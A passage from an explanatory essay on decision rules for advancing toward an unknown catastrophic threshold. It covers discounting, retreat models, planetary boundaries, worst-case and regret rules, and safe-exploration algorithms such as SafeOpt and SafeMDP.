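| 100 years | 74 | 40 | 14 |
| 1,000 years | 97 | 85 | 40 |

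At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a planner facing a delay like Greenland's would accept a 97 per cent chance of eventual ruin. Economists disagree about the rate. Nicholas Stern called for early, intensive emissions cuts, while William Nordhaus preferred gradual ones. *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control* (De Zeeuw and Zemel, 2012) attributes their dispute mainly to their different discount rates. It also cites Martin Weitzman's argument that extreme impacts dominate the calculation if their probabilities are fat-tailed. Weitzman's argument would not settle the matter in the running example, because the damage there has a ceiling.

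Delay has a real advantage, since the planner enjoys the benefits until the catastrophe strikes. It may also be reasonable to discount for the chance that something else will end those benefits first. But that chance alone would justify a rate of 5 per cent a year only if the planner expected the benefits to last just another 20 years. The rest of the discount gives a loss less weight because it happens later. At 5 per cent a year, a death a century from now counts for less than a hundredth as much as a death today.

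That is hard to defend when one generation receives the gains and another bears an irreversible loss. If every year counted equally and the benefits would otherwise have lasted a thousand years, a ten-year delay would save about 1 per cent of them, and the stopping level would fall back to about 10. A firm that would bear the loss itself has a better case for 28.

### Retreat, followed by a new advance

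In Liski and Salanié's analogy, a skater who hears the first crack can still turn back towards the shore. Turning back reduces the damage if the ice breaks, though it doesn't mend the ice.

In the variant with the further loss of 4 per unit, each unit of level yields 0.05 a year while the planner holds it, but adds 4 to the loss if the catastrophe strikes during that time. The chance of a catastrophe in a given year is about a tenth of the legacy, so a unit is worth holding only while the legacy is below 12.5 per cent.

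A planner who has just moved to 40 has a legacy of 40 per cent. Each unit then carries an expected loss of 0.16 a year and brings in only 0.05, so the planner should drop back to 0 at once. After a little over 15 years without a catastrophe, the legacy has fallen to 12.5 per cent and the planner should return to 40, but no higher, because the expected loss from untried levels above 40 would still exceed the benefit.

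Liski and Salanié's second theorem generalises this pattern to cases where Q_D is below Q_E, for best paths that neither reach Q_N nor make the catastrophe certain. A planner whose past record is above Q_E ends up back at that record, while one whose record is below Q_E eventually exceeds that record and approaches Q_E. The size of the legacy affects the retreat but not the level where the planner settles. In a pandemic simulation that begins with 230 infections, the planner imposes a complete lockdown, keeps it for longer if the legacy is higher, and later lets infections return to 230.

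Stopping and starting can also be the best response to delayed news about benefits. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) models a research race in which results arrive late. Competitors alternate between periods of falling investment and periods with no investment. If results arrive without delay, investment stays constant until the competitors become too pessimistic, and then stops for good.

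In Liski and Salanié's model, retreat can reduce the damage from a triggered catastrophe but can never avert it. *The role of coupling and timescales for interacting tipping elements (2025)* describes how some physical systems may instead exceed their threshold briefly without tipping. When the pressure on the system changes faster than the system responds, the largest safe overshoot is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its duration, so doubling the time above the threshold cuts the safe overshoot to about a quarter.

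*Overshooting the critical threshold for the Greenland ice sheet* (Bochow, Poltronieri and colleagues, 2023) finds that returning to below 1.5°C within a few centuries would prevent much of the ice loss, even after warming of 6°C or more. Sea level could still peak several metres higher, even if the ice sheet never moved to a new state. Global Tipping Points reports that slow systems can tolerate temporary overshoots, whereas fast systems are vulnerable even to short overshoots. Retreat is therefore more valuable for a slow system than the model implies, provided it comes in time.

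### How the history of an advance affects its pace

Guillouet and Martimort ask how fast a planner should advance toward the unknown threshold. In their model, passing it raises the rate at which a catastrophe arrives from zero to a fixed positive number, and nothing the planner does afterwards can change that rate. The planner cannot retreat, and standing still earns nothing because income depends on the speed of the advance, as in Kemp's cake problem. Three effects determine the best speed.

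The irreversibility effect occurs even if the planner knows where the threshold is. Each advance uses up some of the remaining safe distance, so the planner goes more slowly than current income alone would justify, and slows further on nearing the threshold. After crossing it, the planner returns to full speed, because going slowly no longer protects anything.

The pseudo-learning effect arises when the threshold's location is unknown. Surviving makes it more likely that the threshold is still ahead, which gives the planner a reason to slow down because there is still something to protect. The learning is "pseudo" because the planner infers this only from the absence of a catastrophe and never observes the threshold itself.

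The end-of-support effect instead makes the planner speed up again near the highest level at which the threshold could lie, because the planner is almost sure to have passed it already. This effect disappears if a crossing is visible immediately, because a planner who has seen no crossing then knows that the threshold is still ahead.

In a numerical example, there is a 90 per cent chance that the planner passed the threshold before starting and a 10 per cent chance that the threshold lies at level 10. Full speed is 2, and a catastrophe follows a crossing after one period on average. The planner starts at a speed of 1.85, compared with 0.59 for a planner who knows that the threshold lies at 10. After about five periods without a catastrophe, the probability that the threshold was passed before the start has fallen to about 6 per cent. The uncertain planner is now nearly sure that the threshold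 lies at 10, has less distance left than the informed planner, and moves more slowly from then on. The end-of-support effect raises the final speed before level 10 by only about a millionth.

Two planners at the same level may therefore need different next steps. If one advanced quickly long ago and then almost stopped, survival is strong evidence that the threshold lies ahead, and caution is worthwhile. Survival is almost no evidence of this for a planner who made most of the advance recently. Guillouet and Martimort show that a planner can still follow a rule based on the level alone, but only by keeping to the original plan throughout, because the rule is wrong for any other history. This is a practical objection to any policy that sets the next step from the present level without accounting for how the planner reached it.

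The model is less useful for deciding whether to stop. If the threshold has a highest possible location, the planner always crosses the threshold eventually. That result fits Kemp's mineral deposit, but not the running example, where the planner can stop at a level and keep its benefits.

### Models in which the catastrophe is always on its way

Older hazard-rate models have no threshold and instead assume a state hazard, a risk that depends on the present level. *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse* (Clarke and Reed, 1994) assumes that this risk never falls as pollution rises. Liski and Salanié show that such a model amounts to treating the catastrophe as already triggered, with a legacy fixed at 100 per cent. In such a model, the planner learns nothing from years without a catastrophe, and if the yearly risk never drops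 towards zero, the catastrophe eventually comes.

Such a threat does not always call for caution. In Tsur and Zemel's model, for example, an aquifer manager pumps more if pumping less cannot lower the risk. Polasky and colleagues set out four cases, using a fishery whose stock may either collapse entirely or survive but grow more slowly from then on.

| | Harvesting does not affect the risk | Harvesting raises the risk |
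|---|---|---|
| The whole stock collapses | Harvest more | Could go either way |
| Growth becomes slower | No change | Harvest less |

An unavoidable risk of collapse works like a higher discount rate. It gives a reason to harvest more now, just as the risk of fire gives a forest owner a reason to cut timber sooner. If leaving more fish lowers the risk, that is a reason to harvest less, and either effect may be larger.

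When growth slows but the stock survives, the manager can still sell any surplus at the same price. A fish left in the water keeps its value, so a risk the manager can't affect gives no reason to change the harvest in advance. If harvesting raises the risk, the only reason to change the harvest is to lower that risk, so the manager harvests less.

De Zeeuw and Zemel apply the comparison to pollution. In their main model, the catastrophe makes each unit of accumulated pollution more harmful. The planner should therefore pollute less even if the yearly risk is constant, because cleaner air or water reduces the harm after the shift. If the risk rises steeply with pollution, the best long-run pollution level is even lower than it would be after the shift, because the planner is also trying to prevent the shift.

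When De Zeeuw and Zemel replace this shift with a "doomsday" that reduces all value to zero, it is optimal to pollute more under a constant risk than under no risk. Pollution has already lowered the value of the world, so doomsday destroys less value in a dirtier world. They warn against basing policy on the doomsday version merely because it is simpler. The case for polluting more depends on two assumptions, that polluting less cannot lower the risk and that it would not leave the world better off after the catastrophe.

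In the model, the planner can also pay in advance to reduce the harm after the shift, as the Netherlands might by strengthening its dikes. The planner should pay at once if protection is cheap, never if it is very expensive, and only after pollution reaches a certain level if the cost is in between. In the last case, the planner pollutes more from the start, before paying for protection, and a catastrophe that strikes during the wait does its full damage.

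## Setting a fixed limit when the odds cannot be trusted

The stopping levels so far all depend on a prior. Under three priors that a planner at level 10 could hardly tell apart, the best plan was to stop at 10, stop at 20 or never stop. A planner who can't justify choosing one prior over the others may prefer the easier task of identifying the lowest level at which the threshold could plausibly lie and setting the limit there. This doesn't require estimating the odds for higher levels.

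### The safe operating space

The best-known limits of this kind are the planetary boundaries. *Planetary Boundaries* (Rockström, Steffen and colleagues, 2009) identifies nine processes that keep the Earth in roughly the condition it has had since the last ice age, including the climate, the ozone layer and the nitrogen cycle. It proposes numerical limits for seven of them. The paper defines a boundary as a value that people choose to stay clear of a threshold, which is a property of the Earth.

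Because scientists can give only a range for the threshold, Rockström and colleagues set the boundary at the cautious end of that range. For carbon dioxide the range was 350 to 550 parts per million, so they set the boundary at 350. They call the region inside all the boundaries the "safe operating space". They acknowledge that a safe distance depends on how much risk a society will accept, which science can't settle.

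Richardson, Steffen and colleagues (2023), in *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries*, kept the carbon dioxide boundary at 350 parts per million, although the top of its range had fallen from 550 to 450 since 2009. The boundary didn't move because the method uses only the bottom of the range, a choice they justify by the precautionary principle. They write that a boundary doesn't mark a single tipping point. A concentration of 350 corresponds to about 1°C of warming, which is stricter than the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C target.

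Rockström and colleagues counted three boundaries as crossed in 2009, and Richardson and colleagues counted six in 2023. The latest assessment, the Planetary Health Check (2026), counts seven. We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026) reports that all seven are further past their limits than ever recorded, and that only ozone depletion and aerosols have improved over the past decade. Part of the rise comes from changes in what was measured, since the 2009 paper had numbers for only seven processes. Richardson and colleagues also added a limit on the share of plant growth that people use, and estimated that it had been crossed in the late nineteenth century.

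### What the limit leaves out

The method doesn't take benefits into account. The boundary for carbon dioxide would still be 350 parts per million if fossil fuels were twice as useful. The method also doesn't assign a probability of catastrophe to levels past the boundary, so a planner can't use it to work out how much worse 440 is than 360.

A fixed limit also provides no rule for those already past it. The Planetary Health Check urges a return to the safe space, but whether to return depends on the kind of hazard. A planner in the running example who has reached 30 safely gains nothing by retreating. Retreat makes sense if the risk comes from staying at a level, or if the system responds slowly enough to tolerate a temporary overshoot. The climate plausibly meets both conditions. Even so, the limit alone doesn't determine how fast to return or which of the seven crossed boundaries to address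 first.

The method may also have made the published limits too lax. Rockström and colleagues set each boundary on the assumption that none of the others had been crossed, but seven now have been. Richardson and colleagues cite evidence that crossing the climate boundary can make risk rise more steeply for living systems, and that crossing the boundary for living systems can do the same to climate risk.

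Defenders of fixed limits answer some of these objections. Rockström and colleagues argue that thresholds exist whatever people prefer or find politically feasible. That is a good reason to ignore costs when estimating a threshold, but a weaker reason to ignore them when setting the boundary, because they describe its distance from the threshold as a choice. They also write that their approach "does not offer a roadmap for sustainable development" and leaves societies free to choose their own path within the limits. Richardson and colleagues say that no theory yet identifies where a rising risk becomes a very high one, and if so, any odds given to a planner who demanded them would be invented.

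*Safe and just Earth system boundaries* extends the method by adding limits on significant harm to people and adopting whichever limit is stricter. For climate and aerosols, that is the limit on harm to people. The extended method counts more of the damage but still leaves out the benefits.

### Worst cases and regrets

Setting a limit at the lowest plausible threshold is a worst-case rule, which decision theorists call maximin. The planner picks the plan whose worst outcome is least bad. In the running example, where holding level Q is worth 80 + Q, any advance could leave the planner with nothing, while staying at 0 guarantees 80. The planner therefore stays at 0, and would do so even if each unit of advance added 1,000.

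Something close to this has happened with the planetary boundary for "novel entities", which are mainly synthetic chemicals and materials. Richardson and colleagues set the limit at zero for those without a full safety assessment. Jahnke, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities*, call this limit unattainable, and undesirable because societies rely on what these substances do. The limit also does not help regulators decide which chemicals or regions matter most. The criticism comes partly from inside the planetary boundaries project, since Boris Sakschewski, who co-wrote the paper, is also lead author of the 2026 Planetary Health Check.

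Jahnke and colleagues propose "operational precaution", which tolerates some uncertainty and would track how much of these substances is produced, how they accumulate in the environment and how they affect ecosystems. The revised limit would be usable, but somebody would again have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which a limit of zero had avoided.

Another rule that needs no probabilities is to minimise the largest regret. Regret is the difference between what the planner gets and what a planner who knew the threshold would have got. Suppose the planner stops at 10. If the threshold is at 100, the planner gets 90 and an informed planner would have got nearly 180, so the regret is about 90. If the threshold is just short of 10, the planner gets nothing and an informed planner would have got almost 90, so the regret is again about 90. Stopping earlier would increase the first regret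 and stopping later would increase the second, so the largest regret is smallest at 10.

This level depends on the regret calculation's assumption that the threshold is at most 100, so its match with the stopping level under the uniform prior is not independent support for it. The table assumes that benefits continue up to whatever bound the planner chooses.

| Highest possible threshold | Worst-case rule stops at | Regret rule and uniform prior stop at | Largest regret at that level |
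|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 120 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 200 | 0 | 60 | 140 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 460 | 540 |

Each unit added to the bound above 80 moves the stopping level by half a unit. Without a bound, every plan has unlimited regret and the rule can't rank them. So a planner who refuses to give odds for distant thresholds still has to say how distant a threshold could be, which is the part of the prior for which experience provides the least evidence.

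The regret rule's agreement with the uniform prior also depends on a constant gain per unit. Suppose instead that level Q is worth 80 plus ten times the square root of Q. The value still reaches 180 at level 100, but much of the gain comes early. With a bound of 100, the regret rule now stops at 1, while the expected-value rule with a uniform prior stops at about 14. The regret rule depends on the whole gain left beyond the stopping point, whereas the expected-value rule depends on the gain from the next unit, which is large at first.

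Knowledge about the bottom of the range is more helpful. Suppose, with the original values, that research rules out any threshold below 15. The worst-case planner, the planner who minimises regret and the planner with a uniform prior over the remaining levels then all go to 15 and stop. For the planner with the uniform prior, the next unit carries an expected loss of 95/85. If only the first 5 units are known to be safe, the worst-case planner stops at 5 and the other two go on to 10. In this example the rules disagree only when fewer than 10 units are known to be safe.

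### When the edge of the risky zone is the right place to stop

An older version of the fixed limit comes from conservation economics. In 1952 Siegfried Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a "safe minimum standard" for resources such as animal species and groundwater basins, which people can use safely up to a point, beyond which the resources may collapse. The standard might be a minimum breeding population or habitat area. Under the general rule given in *Safe Minimum Standard (SMS)* (Nævdal 2013), managers should sort their possible actions into risky and non-risky ones and choose among the non-risky.

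Richard Bishop defended the safe minimum standard in the 1970s with worst-case reasoning. Margolis and Nævdal (2004) object in *Safe Minimum Standards in Dynamic Resource Problems* that this amounts to treating the worst outcome as certain. Later studies found plausible cases in which letting a species go extinct was clearly the better choice. Bishop came to recommend dropping the standard when its cost was "intolerably high", but nobody could specify what cost would qualify.

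Margolis and Nævdal looked for conditions under which ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend the standard. In their model, pollution builds up and partly decays each year. Up to a known edge there is no risk. Beyond it there is a state hazard that rises with the level of pollution. Holding at the edge for good is the best policy if

c ≤ λ × L / (r + δ)

Here c is the saving from emitting one more unit, λ is the amount by which that unit raises the yearly risk, r is the discount rate and δ is the share of pollution that decays each year. L is the discounted loss from the catastrophe minus the cost of keeping pollution down, which the planner no longer pays after the catastrophe. The right-hand side is the expected loss from one more unit, added up over the years it remains.

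For example, if the discount rate and the decay rate are both 5 per cent, the loss is 100 and the saving is 1, an extra unit carries the equivalent of ten years of added risk. The manager should hold at the edge if each unit beyond it adds at least 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk.

An advantage of this condition is that a manager needs only minimum values for the loss and for the rise in risk, because higher values strengthen the case for holding. If the condition fails, the manager needs much more information to find the best policy. The same condition applies if a species might die out even without human interference, though the standard is then no longer strictly safe.

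The condition fails whenever the risk sets in gradually enough. If λ is zero at the edge, the first small step beyond it adds almost no risk, so the best policy always accepts some risk, however large the loss.

Margolis and Nævdal suggest that their results carry over to an uncertain edge if the manager uses its lowest possible location. That works only if the average risk rises at a positive rate from that point. Suppose the edge is equally likely to lie anywhere from 350 to 450. Just above 350, the planner has probably not reached it, and if they have, the risk is still tiny. The average risk therefore starts with a slope of zero, and the planner should go somewhat past 350. The running example meets the equivalent requirement, because a uniform prior has its full density at the bottom of the range.

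People can also create sharp thresholds. Under the US Clean Air Act, a local authority whose air exceeds a federal limit risks losing control over its development policy. Margolis and Nævdal point out that this gives the authority good reason to treat the limit as a safe minimum standard, even if the harm to health increases smoothly. Self-imposed limits, such as the capability thresholds in AI developers' policies, create less sharp thresholds because those who set them can change them.

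### When steady management shrinks the safe space

People who set a fixed limit assume that the threshold will not move while they manage the system. In *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*, Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015) used computer models of a lake, a fishery and a cattle range to test what happens when managers also try to keep conditions steady from year to year. Each of these systems can collapse into a worse state.

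The lake is modelled on Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. It stays clear if it receives less than 1.47 grams of phosphorus per square metre a year and turns murky above 1.84. In the simulations, the operator of a sewage plant counters each recent shock by releasing slightly more or less phosphorus. This reduces year-to-year variation but increases variation over periods longer than about six years. The lake then turns murky at a lower phosphorus load than it would without the smoothing, probably because slow swings push it in the same direction for many years in a row.

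In the fishery, smoothing the catch made the stock collapse at a lower harvest rate. Smoothing also raised the average catch slightly, so heavier fishing explains part of that result. On the range, when managers steadied the grass by controlling woody plants, it collapsed with fewer cattle than before. When they instead evened out the slow swings and let the grass vary more from year to year, it stayed plentiful at every number of cattle tested.

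These results come from models and concern the size and timing of fluctuations. They count against treating a limit as a target and correcting every deviation from it, since the correction can bring the threshold closer. Staying further below the limit on average is still consistent with these results.

A planner can also base each year's decision on the system's current condition instead of a fixed limit. Quinn, Reed and Keller (2017), in *Direct policy search for robust multi-objective management*, designed such rules for a town that pollutes a lake it understands poorly. The rules gave better trade-offs between the town's income and the chance of crossing the threshold than schedules fixed in advance.

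### Aversion to unknown odds

A planner may write down a prior without having much confidence in it. Economists call uncertainty about the odds "ambiguity", and many people dislike it more than a gamble with known odds. *Ambiguous tipping points* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2016) presents a climate model in which the policymaker shares this dislike, treating ordinary variation in temperature as a normal risk but being more averse to uncertainty about the tipping point.

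The aversion affects both costs that a possible tipping point adds to a tonne of emissions. An averse policymaker may pay more to lower the chance of tipping, and also gives a different weight to the extra harm that the tonne does after tipping.

Neither channel always leads to more caution. Suppose a planner has 100, a catastrophe would leave 20, and the planner can pay to cut its probability by ten percentage points. A planner who cares only about the average would pay 8, whatever the starting probability. An averse planner who maximises the expected logarithm of what is left would pay about 15 to cut the probability from 10 per cent to zero, but only about 3.5 to cut it from 90 per cent to 80. In the second case the catastrophe will probably happen anyway, and spending on prevention would leave the planner with less money when it is needed most.

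In the climate model the chance of tipping in any one year is small, so aversion raises the value of prevention. The second channel often lowers the carbon tax, but its effect is smaller. In the working-paper version, Lemoine and Traeger raised the policymaker's aversion from none to an extreme level. This raised the best tax in 2015 by 6 per cent for tipping points of medium strength. By 2050 the increase was 12 per cent for the tipping point that strengthens warming and 7 per cent for the one that weakens carbon sinks. Peak warming changed by less than 0.2°C.

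Even extreme ambiguity aversion affected the tax less than a change in the prior did. Lowering the highest possible threshold from 4.27°C to 3°C raised the 2015 tax by about a fifth for the strongest tipping points. The small effect of aversion may reflect how mild the model's catastrophe is. The model's policymaker also still starts from a uniform prior. Ambiguity aversion adjusts the answer that a doubtful prior gives, so it is of little help to someone who has no prior.

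### The risks of stopping

Margolis and Nævdal describe the popular form of the precautionary principle as avoiding altogether any risk of damage that is highly uncertain, possibly severe and probably irreversible. The usual objection is that stopping has risks too, because a society that halts an advance may lack the medicine or energy supply that would have protected it from something else.

An outside danger is a serious problem for the worst-case rule. Suppose that in the running example such a danger has a 10 per cent chance of destroying everything, and that reaching level 20 would provide the means to prevent it. Every plan, including standing still, could then end with everything destroyed, so the rule gives no reason to choose one over another.

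Expected value still gives an answer. With the uniform prior and the outside danger, the plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Chance of avoiding both catastrophes | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at 0 | 90% | 72 |
| Stop at 10 | 81% | 72.9 |
| Stop at 20 | 80% | 80 |

The outside danger has doubled the best stopping level, from 10 to 20. A danger of just over 1 per cent would have been enough, because stopping at 20 was only slightly worse than stopping at 10 to begin with. But standing still remains the plan most likely to avoid ruin unless the outside danger exceeds 20 per cent, so the objection supports less than the people who raise it often want. Anyone who defends an advance as safer has to show that it removes more risk than it creates.

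The case against a limit also requires that advancing removes the outside danger. If that danger is the same at every level, it reduces the value of every plan by the same proportion, and the best stopping level is still 10.

Reversibility is a better reason for precaution than the worst case, because a planner who has stopped can usually start again but can't go back after crossing the threshold. The option to start again is valuable only if the planner can learn in the meantime. Waiting at a safe level doesn't by itself reveal where the threshold is, but research might. Suppose a study could establish, without any risk, whether the threshold lies below 10. There is a 10 per cent chance that it does, in which case the planner stays at 0 and has 80. Otherwise the planner goes safely to 10 and has 90. The expected value with the study is 89, compared with 81 for advancing to 10 without it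 and 80 for staying at 0.

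## Advancing only as far as present measurements can certify

A study that rules out a nearby threshold is worth more if the planner can repeat it from each new level. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a machine (the "agent") learns by trying actions and observing the rewards, have turned this idea into algorithms for *safe exploration*. Ordinary reinforcement learning accepts failures during training if the agent performs well at the end. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) defines safe exploration as also requiring every policy the agent follows during training to be safe.

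The planner in the running example could not explore like this, because the only evidence was whether a catastrophe had happened. Safe exploration needs a *margin*, a measure of how much safety is left that reaches zero at the threshold. An engineer who sends increasingly heavy lorries over a bridge has a margin if she measures how far it sags under each one, but not if she notes only that it is still standing.

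### Enlarging the safe set

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm for problems such as choosing electrode settings for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad setting can be painful. Each trial gives a noisy measurement of how well a setting works, and the true result must never fall below a known minimum, h. The margin is the amount by which the result exceeds h.

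1. It starts from at least one setting that the user already knows to be safe.

2. It measures the result there and puts an error band around it. The band comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar settings tend to have similar results, so a measurement at one setting also narrows the band at its neighbours.

3. It adds an untried setting x′ to the safe set if l(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h for some safe setting x. Here l(x) is the lower end of the error band at x, d is the distance between the two settings, and L is the most that the result can change per unit of distance.

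4. It chooses what to measure next from the safe settings that might turn out to be the best and those where a good reading would enlarge the safe set. Among these it picks the one with the widest error band, and then it repeats the process.

Suppose a planner at level 0 measures a margin of 12, plus or minus 2, and knows that the margin can fall by at most 0.5 per unit of level. The margin is at least 10 and would take at least 20 units to reach zero, so the planner can certify a step of 20. In the table, the margin actually falls by 0.3 per unit, which puts the threshold at 40, but the planner doesn't know the rate or the threshold.

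| Level | Measured margin | Lowest plausible margin | Certified step | Safe set reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 ± 2 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 6 ± 2 | 4 | 8 | 28 |
| 28 | 3.6 ± 2 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 31.2 |
| 31.2 | 2.6 ± 2 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 32.5 |

The steps shrink as the planner nears the threshold, even though the planner has no prior for its location. The planner never gets past about 33, where the true margin and the error are both 2. Four times as many measurements would typically halve the error, and the planner could then reach almost 37. Better measurement therefore extends the safe set, which waiting at a safe level did not do in the running example.

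Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on recorded film ratings. The aim was to find films a user would like without recommending any that the user rated below the overall average. For one user, SafeOpt began with *Return of the Jedi* and went on to *The Empire Strikes Back* and *Stargate*, and its first four recommendations were all rated above that average. An algorithm with no safety rule recommended a film rated below the average on its fourth try. Over the whole test, SafeOpt made unsafe recommendations very rarely.

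### The guarantee and its conditions

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting SafeOpt tries is safe. With the same probability, it also finds, after a finite number of trials, a setting within a chosen tolerance of the best one it could have reached safely. The user chooses δ. If δ is 1 per cent, the chance of even one unsafe trial is at most 1 per cent, however long the run lasts.

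This holds only under certain conditions. The last one in the table is part of the set-up, in which the unknown function stays fixed.

| Condition | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| The starting settings are safe | The first trial does the damage |
| The result changes by at most L per unit of distance | The certified steps are too long |
| A known number bounds the overall roughness of the function | The error bands are too narrow |
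| Measurement errors are bounded and average out to zero | Repeated measurements settle on a wrong value |
| The function does not change over time | Old certificates expire without notice |

Sui and colleagues call the task "hopeless" without any assumptions, since the agent would not even know where to begin.

The bound on roughness (technically, on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space) has caused much of the trouble in practice. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report that every implementation they knew of had replaced the theorem's error bands with a rule of thumb, and so lost the guarantee. They propose a version whose safety does not depend on the roughness bound but still depends on L and a bound on the measurement noise. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that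 setting the roughness bound too low led to significant safety violations in numerical experiments, and concludes that nobody can at present ensure that algorithms relying on this bound are safe in practice.

Setting the bound very high may make the algorithm far too cautious, as *PACSBO* (2024) points out. *PACSBO* instead estimates the bound from data, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proves a safety guarantee for an algorithm that does so. The 2025 paper also notes that L is about as hard to estimate as the roughness bound. All the data come from places the agent has already visited, so relying on an estimate made from them means predicting that unvisited places are no rougher, which somebody worried about a threshold is unsure of.

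### False certificates and empty ones

If the planner in the example had put the fastest possible fall at 0.2 per unit instead of 0.5, the same measurement of 12 ± 2 would have certified a step of 50, which goes 10 units past the threshold. The measurement would not have revealed the mistake.

The certificate can also fail because of a sudden drop in the margin, even when the assumed rate looks right. If the margin stays at 12 up to level 15 and then drops to zero, readings taken before the drop show no decline, yet the certificate for 20 units is false. A planner who allows for such a drop has to raise the limit on how fast the margin can fall. If the margin could lose 12 within a single unit, the measurement certifies a step of only 0.83. If it could vanish over no distance, the certified step is zero.

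So the method doesn't help a planner who fears a cliff, because the certificate is false if the planner ignores the cliff and certifies nothing if the planner allows for it. The running example has this problem because its only measurement, "no catastrophe yet", is the same at every level up to the threshold. To use the method for AI, a developer would need a test whose score declined steadily as a dangerous scale came near.

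A limit that is too high at least errs on the safe side. With a limit of 1 per unit, the first certified step would be 10 units, and a planner who can take small steps would need more of them to get to the same place. A planner who can advance only 25 units at a time could not move even under the correct limit of 0.5, because the first certificate covers only 20.

### A way back

SafeOpt can try any setting in the safe set, whatever it tried before, but a robot has to travel from its current location to reach a new one. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) gives the example of a Mars rover that may find flat, harmless ground at the bottom of a crater and then be unable to climb out.

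Their algorithm, SafeMDP, adds a place to the safe set only if it passes three tests. Measurements must certify its margin, as in SafeOpt; the rover must be able to reach it from the existing safe set; and the rover must be able to return to that set through certified places only, a property called *returnability*. The guarantee again holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and it covers every place along the rover's path. In addition to SafeOpt's conditions, it requires that the rover know where each action will take it and be able to travel safely between any two of its starting places.

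Turchetta and colleagues simulated the rover on real elevation data from a 120-by-70-metre area with a crater in one corner. SafeMDP explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater. A version without the returnability test soon reached a spot from which it had no safe path to its next target. A version that ignored steepness crossed the crater's edge and then attempted an unsafe move.

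However, the simulation did not test the theorem, because Turchetta and colleagues used less cautious error bands than the theorem requires and aimed for safety in each round of measurement instead of over the whole run. If each of 525 rounds carried an independent 1 per cent risk, the chance of getting through all of them safely would be about half of one per cent.

Returnability also matters outside robotics. Publishing an AI model's parameters fails the returnability test even if the model has done no harm so far. A climate planner would need a certificate that covers both today's temperature and the warming still to come after emissions are cut.

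Algorithms published in 2026 relax some of these conditions. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) allows for a rover that skids. A place then counts as safe only if the rover can get there and back without leaving the safe places, however it skids. The method still requires the probabilities of the different skids to be known. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) handles uncertainty about how a robot moves by requiring each plan to be safe under every model in a sample of possible motion models. The method was tested on real robots, and its guarantee also depends on regularity conditions.

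*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) presents an algorithm that requires L but not the roughness bound. It estimates safety at each place by averaging the measurements taken within some distance of it. In the paper's tests, it found nearly three times as many safe states as an algorithm based on Gaussian processes, with far less computation and no violations. However, the error never falls below L times the averaging distance. In the example, with L at 0.5 and averaging over 4 units, the error would stay at 2 or more however many measurements were taken, and the planner would again stop at about 33.

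Another way to allow for error is to use only part of the margin that a measurement certifies. The algorithm in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) never lets one update reduce a margin by more than half of its lowest plausible value. In the example, this would cut the first step from 20 units to 10. The algorithm guarantees that the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − Tδ, where T is the number of updates, so 99 per cent safety over 1,000 updates requires a δ of at most one in 100,000.

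### Asking for help

Suppose the agent has no margin to measure and knows of no safe starting point. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives such an agent a mentor. In each round the agent faces a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, but the agent never observes this probability. The product of these probabilities across rounds is the chance of surviving all of them. Regret here is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's.

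The agent may also assume that advice carries over between similar situations. Under this assumption, if the agent uses the mentor's action from one situation in another, the extra risk is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption *local generalization*, and it serves the same purpose as the limit L in SafeOpt.

Their first result is that an agent with no further knowledge of the mentor must keep asking at a steady rate to avoid near-certain catastrophe in the worst case. If the share of rounds in which it asks falls to zero as the number of rounds grows, its worst-case regret goes to 1, meaning that the mentor would certainly have survived and the agent almost certainly does not.

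The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, so that advice about one section reveals nothing about the next. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 questions. At least nine-tenths of the sections never get a question, and in those the agent has to guess between two actions. A single wrong guess carries a risk of catastrophe of at most 1 in 20,000, and half that on average when the constant is 1. But the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, and its chance of surviving them all is roughly 1 in 77,000. Asking once in every section would have prevented this, but would have taken 10,000 questions. In the worst case no such budget is enough, because longer runs can have more sections, and the number of sections can outgrow the number of questions.

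The positive result adds the condition that the mentor's policy comes from a known and learnable family. "Learnable" here means that the family has finite VC or Littlestone dimension, which limits how many different patterns of behaviour it can produce. For example, if each surgeon operates on tumours above some personal cut-off size, their policies form such a family, provided that the cases they see are sufficiently spread out. The agent occasionally asks the mentor at random, and gives less weight to policies that disagree with the answers. It also asks when it is about to take an action and the present situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took that action. The weighting keeps the number of mistakes small, and the questions about unfamiliar situations limit the harm from each mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that regret and the share of rounds with a question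 then both go to zero as the number of rounds grows.

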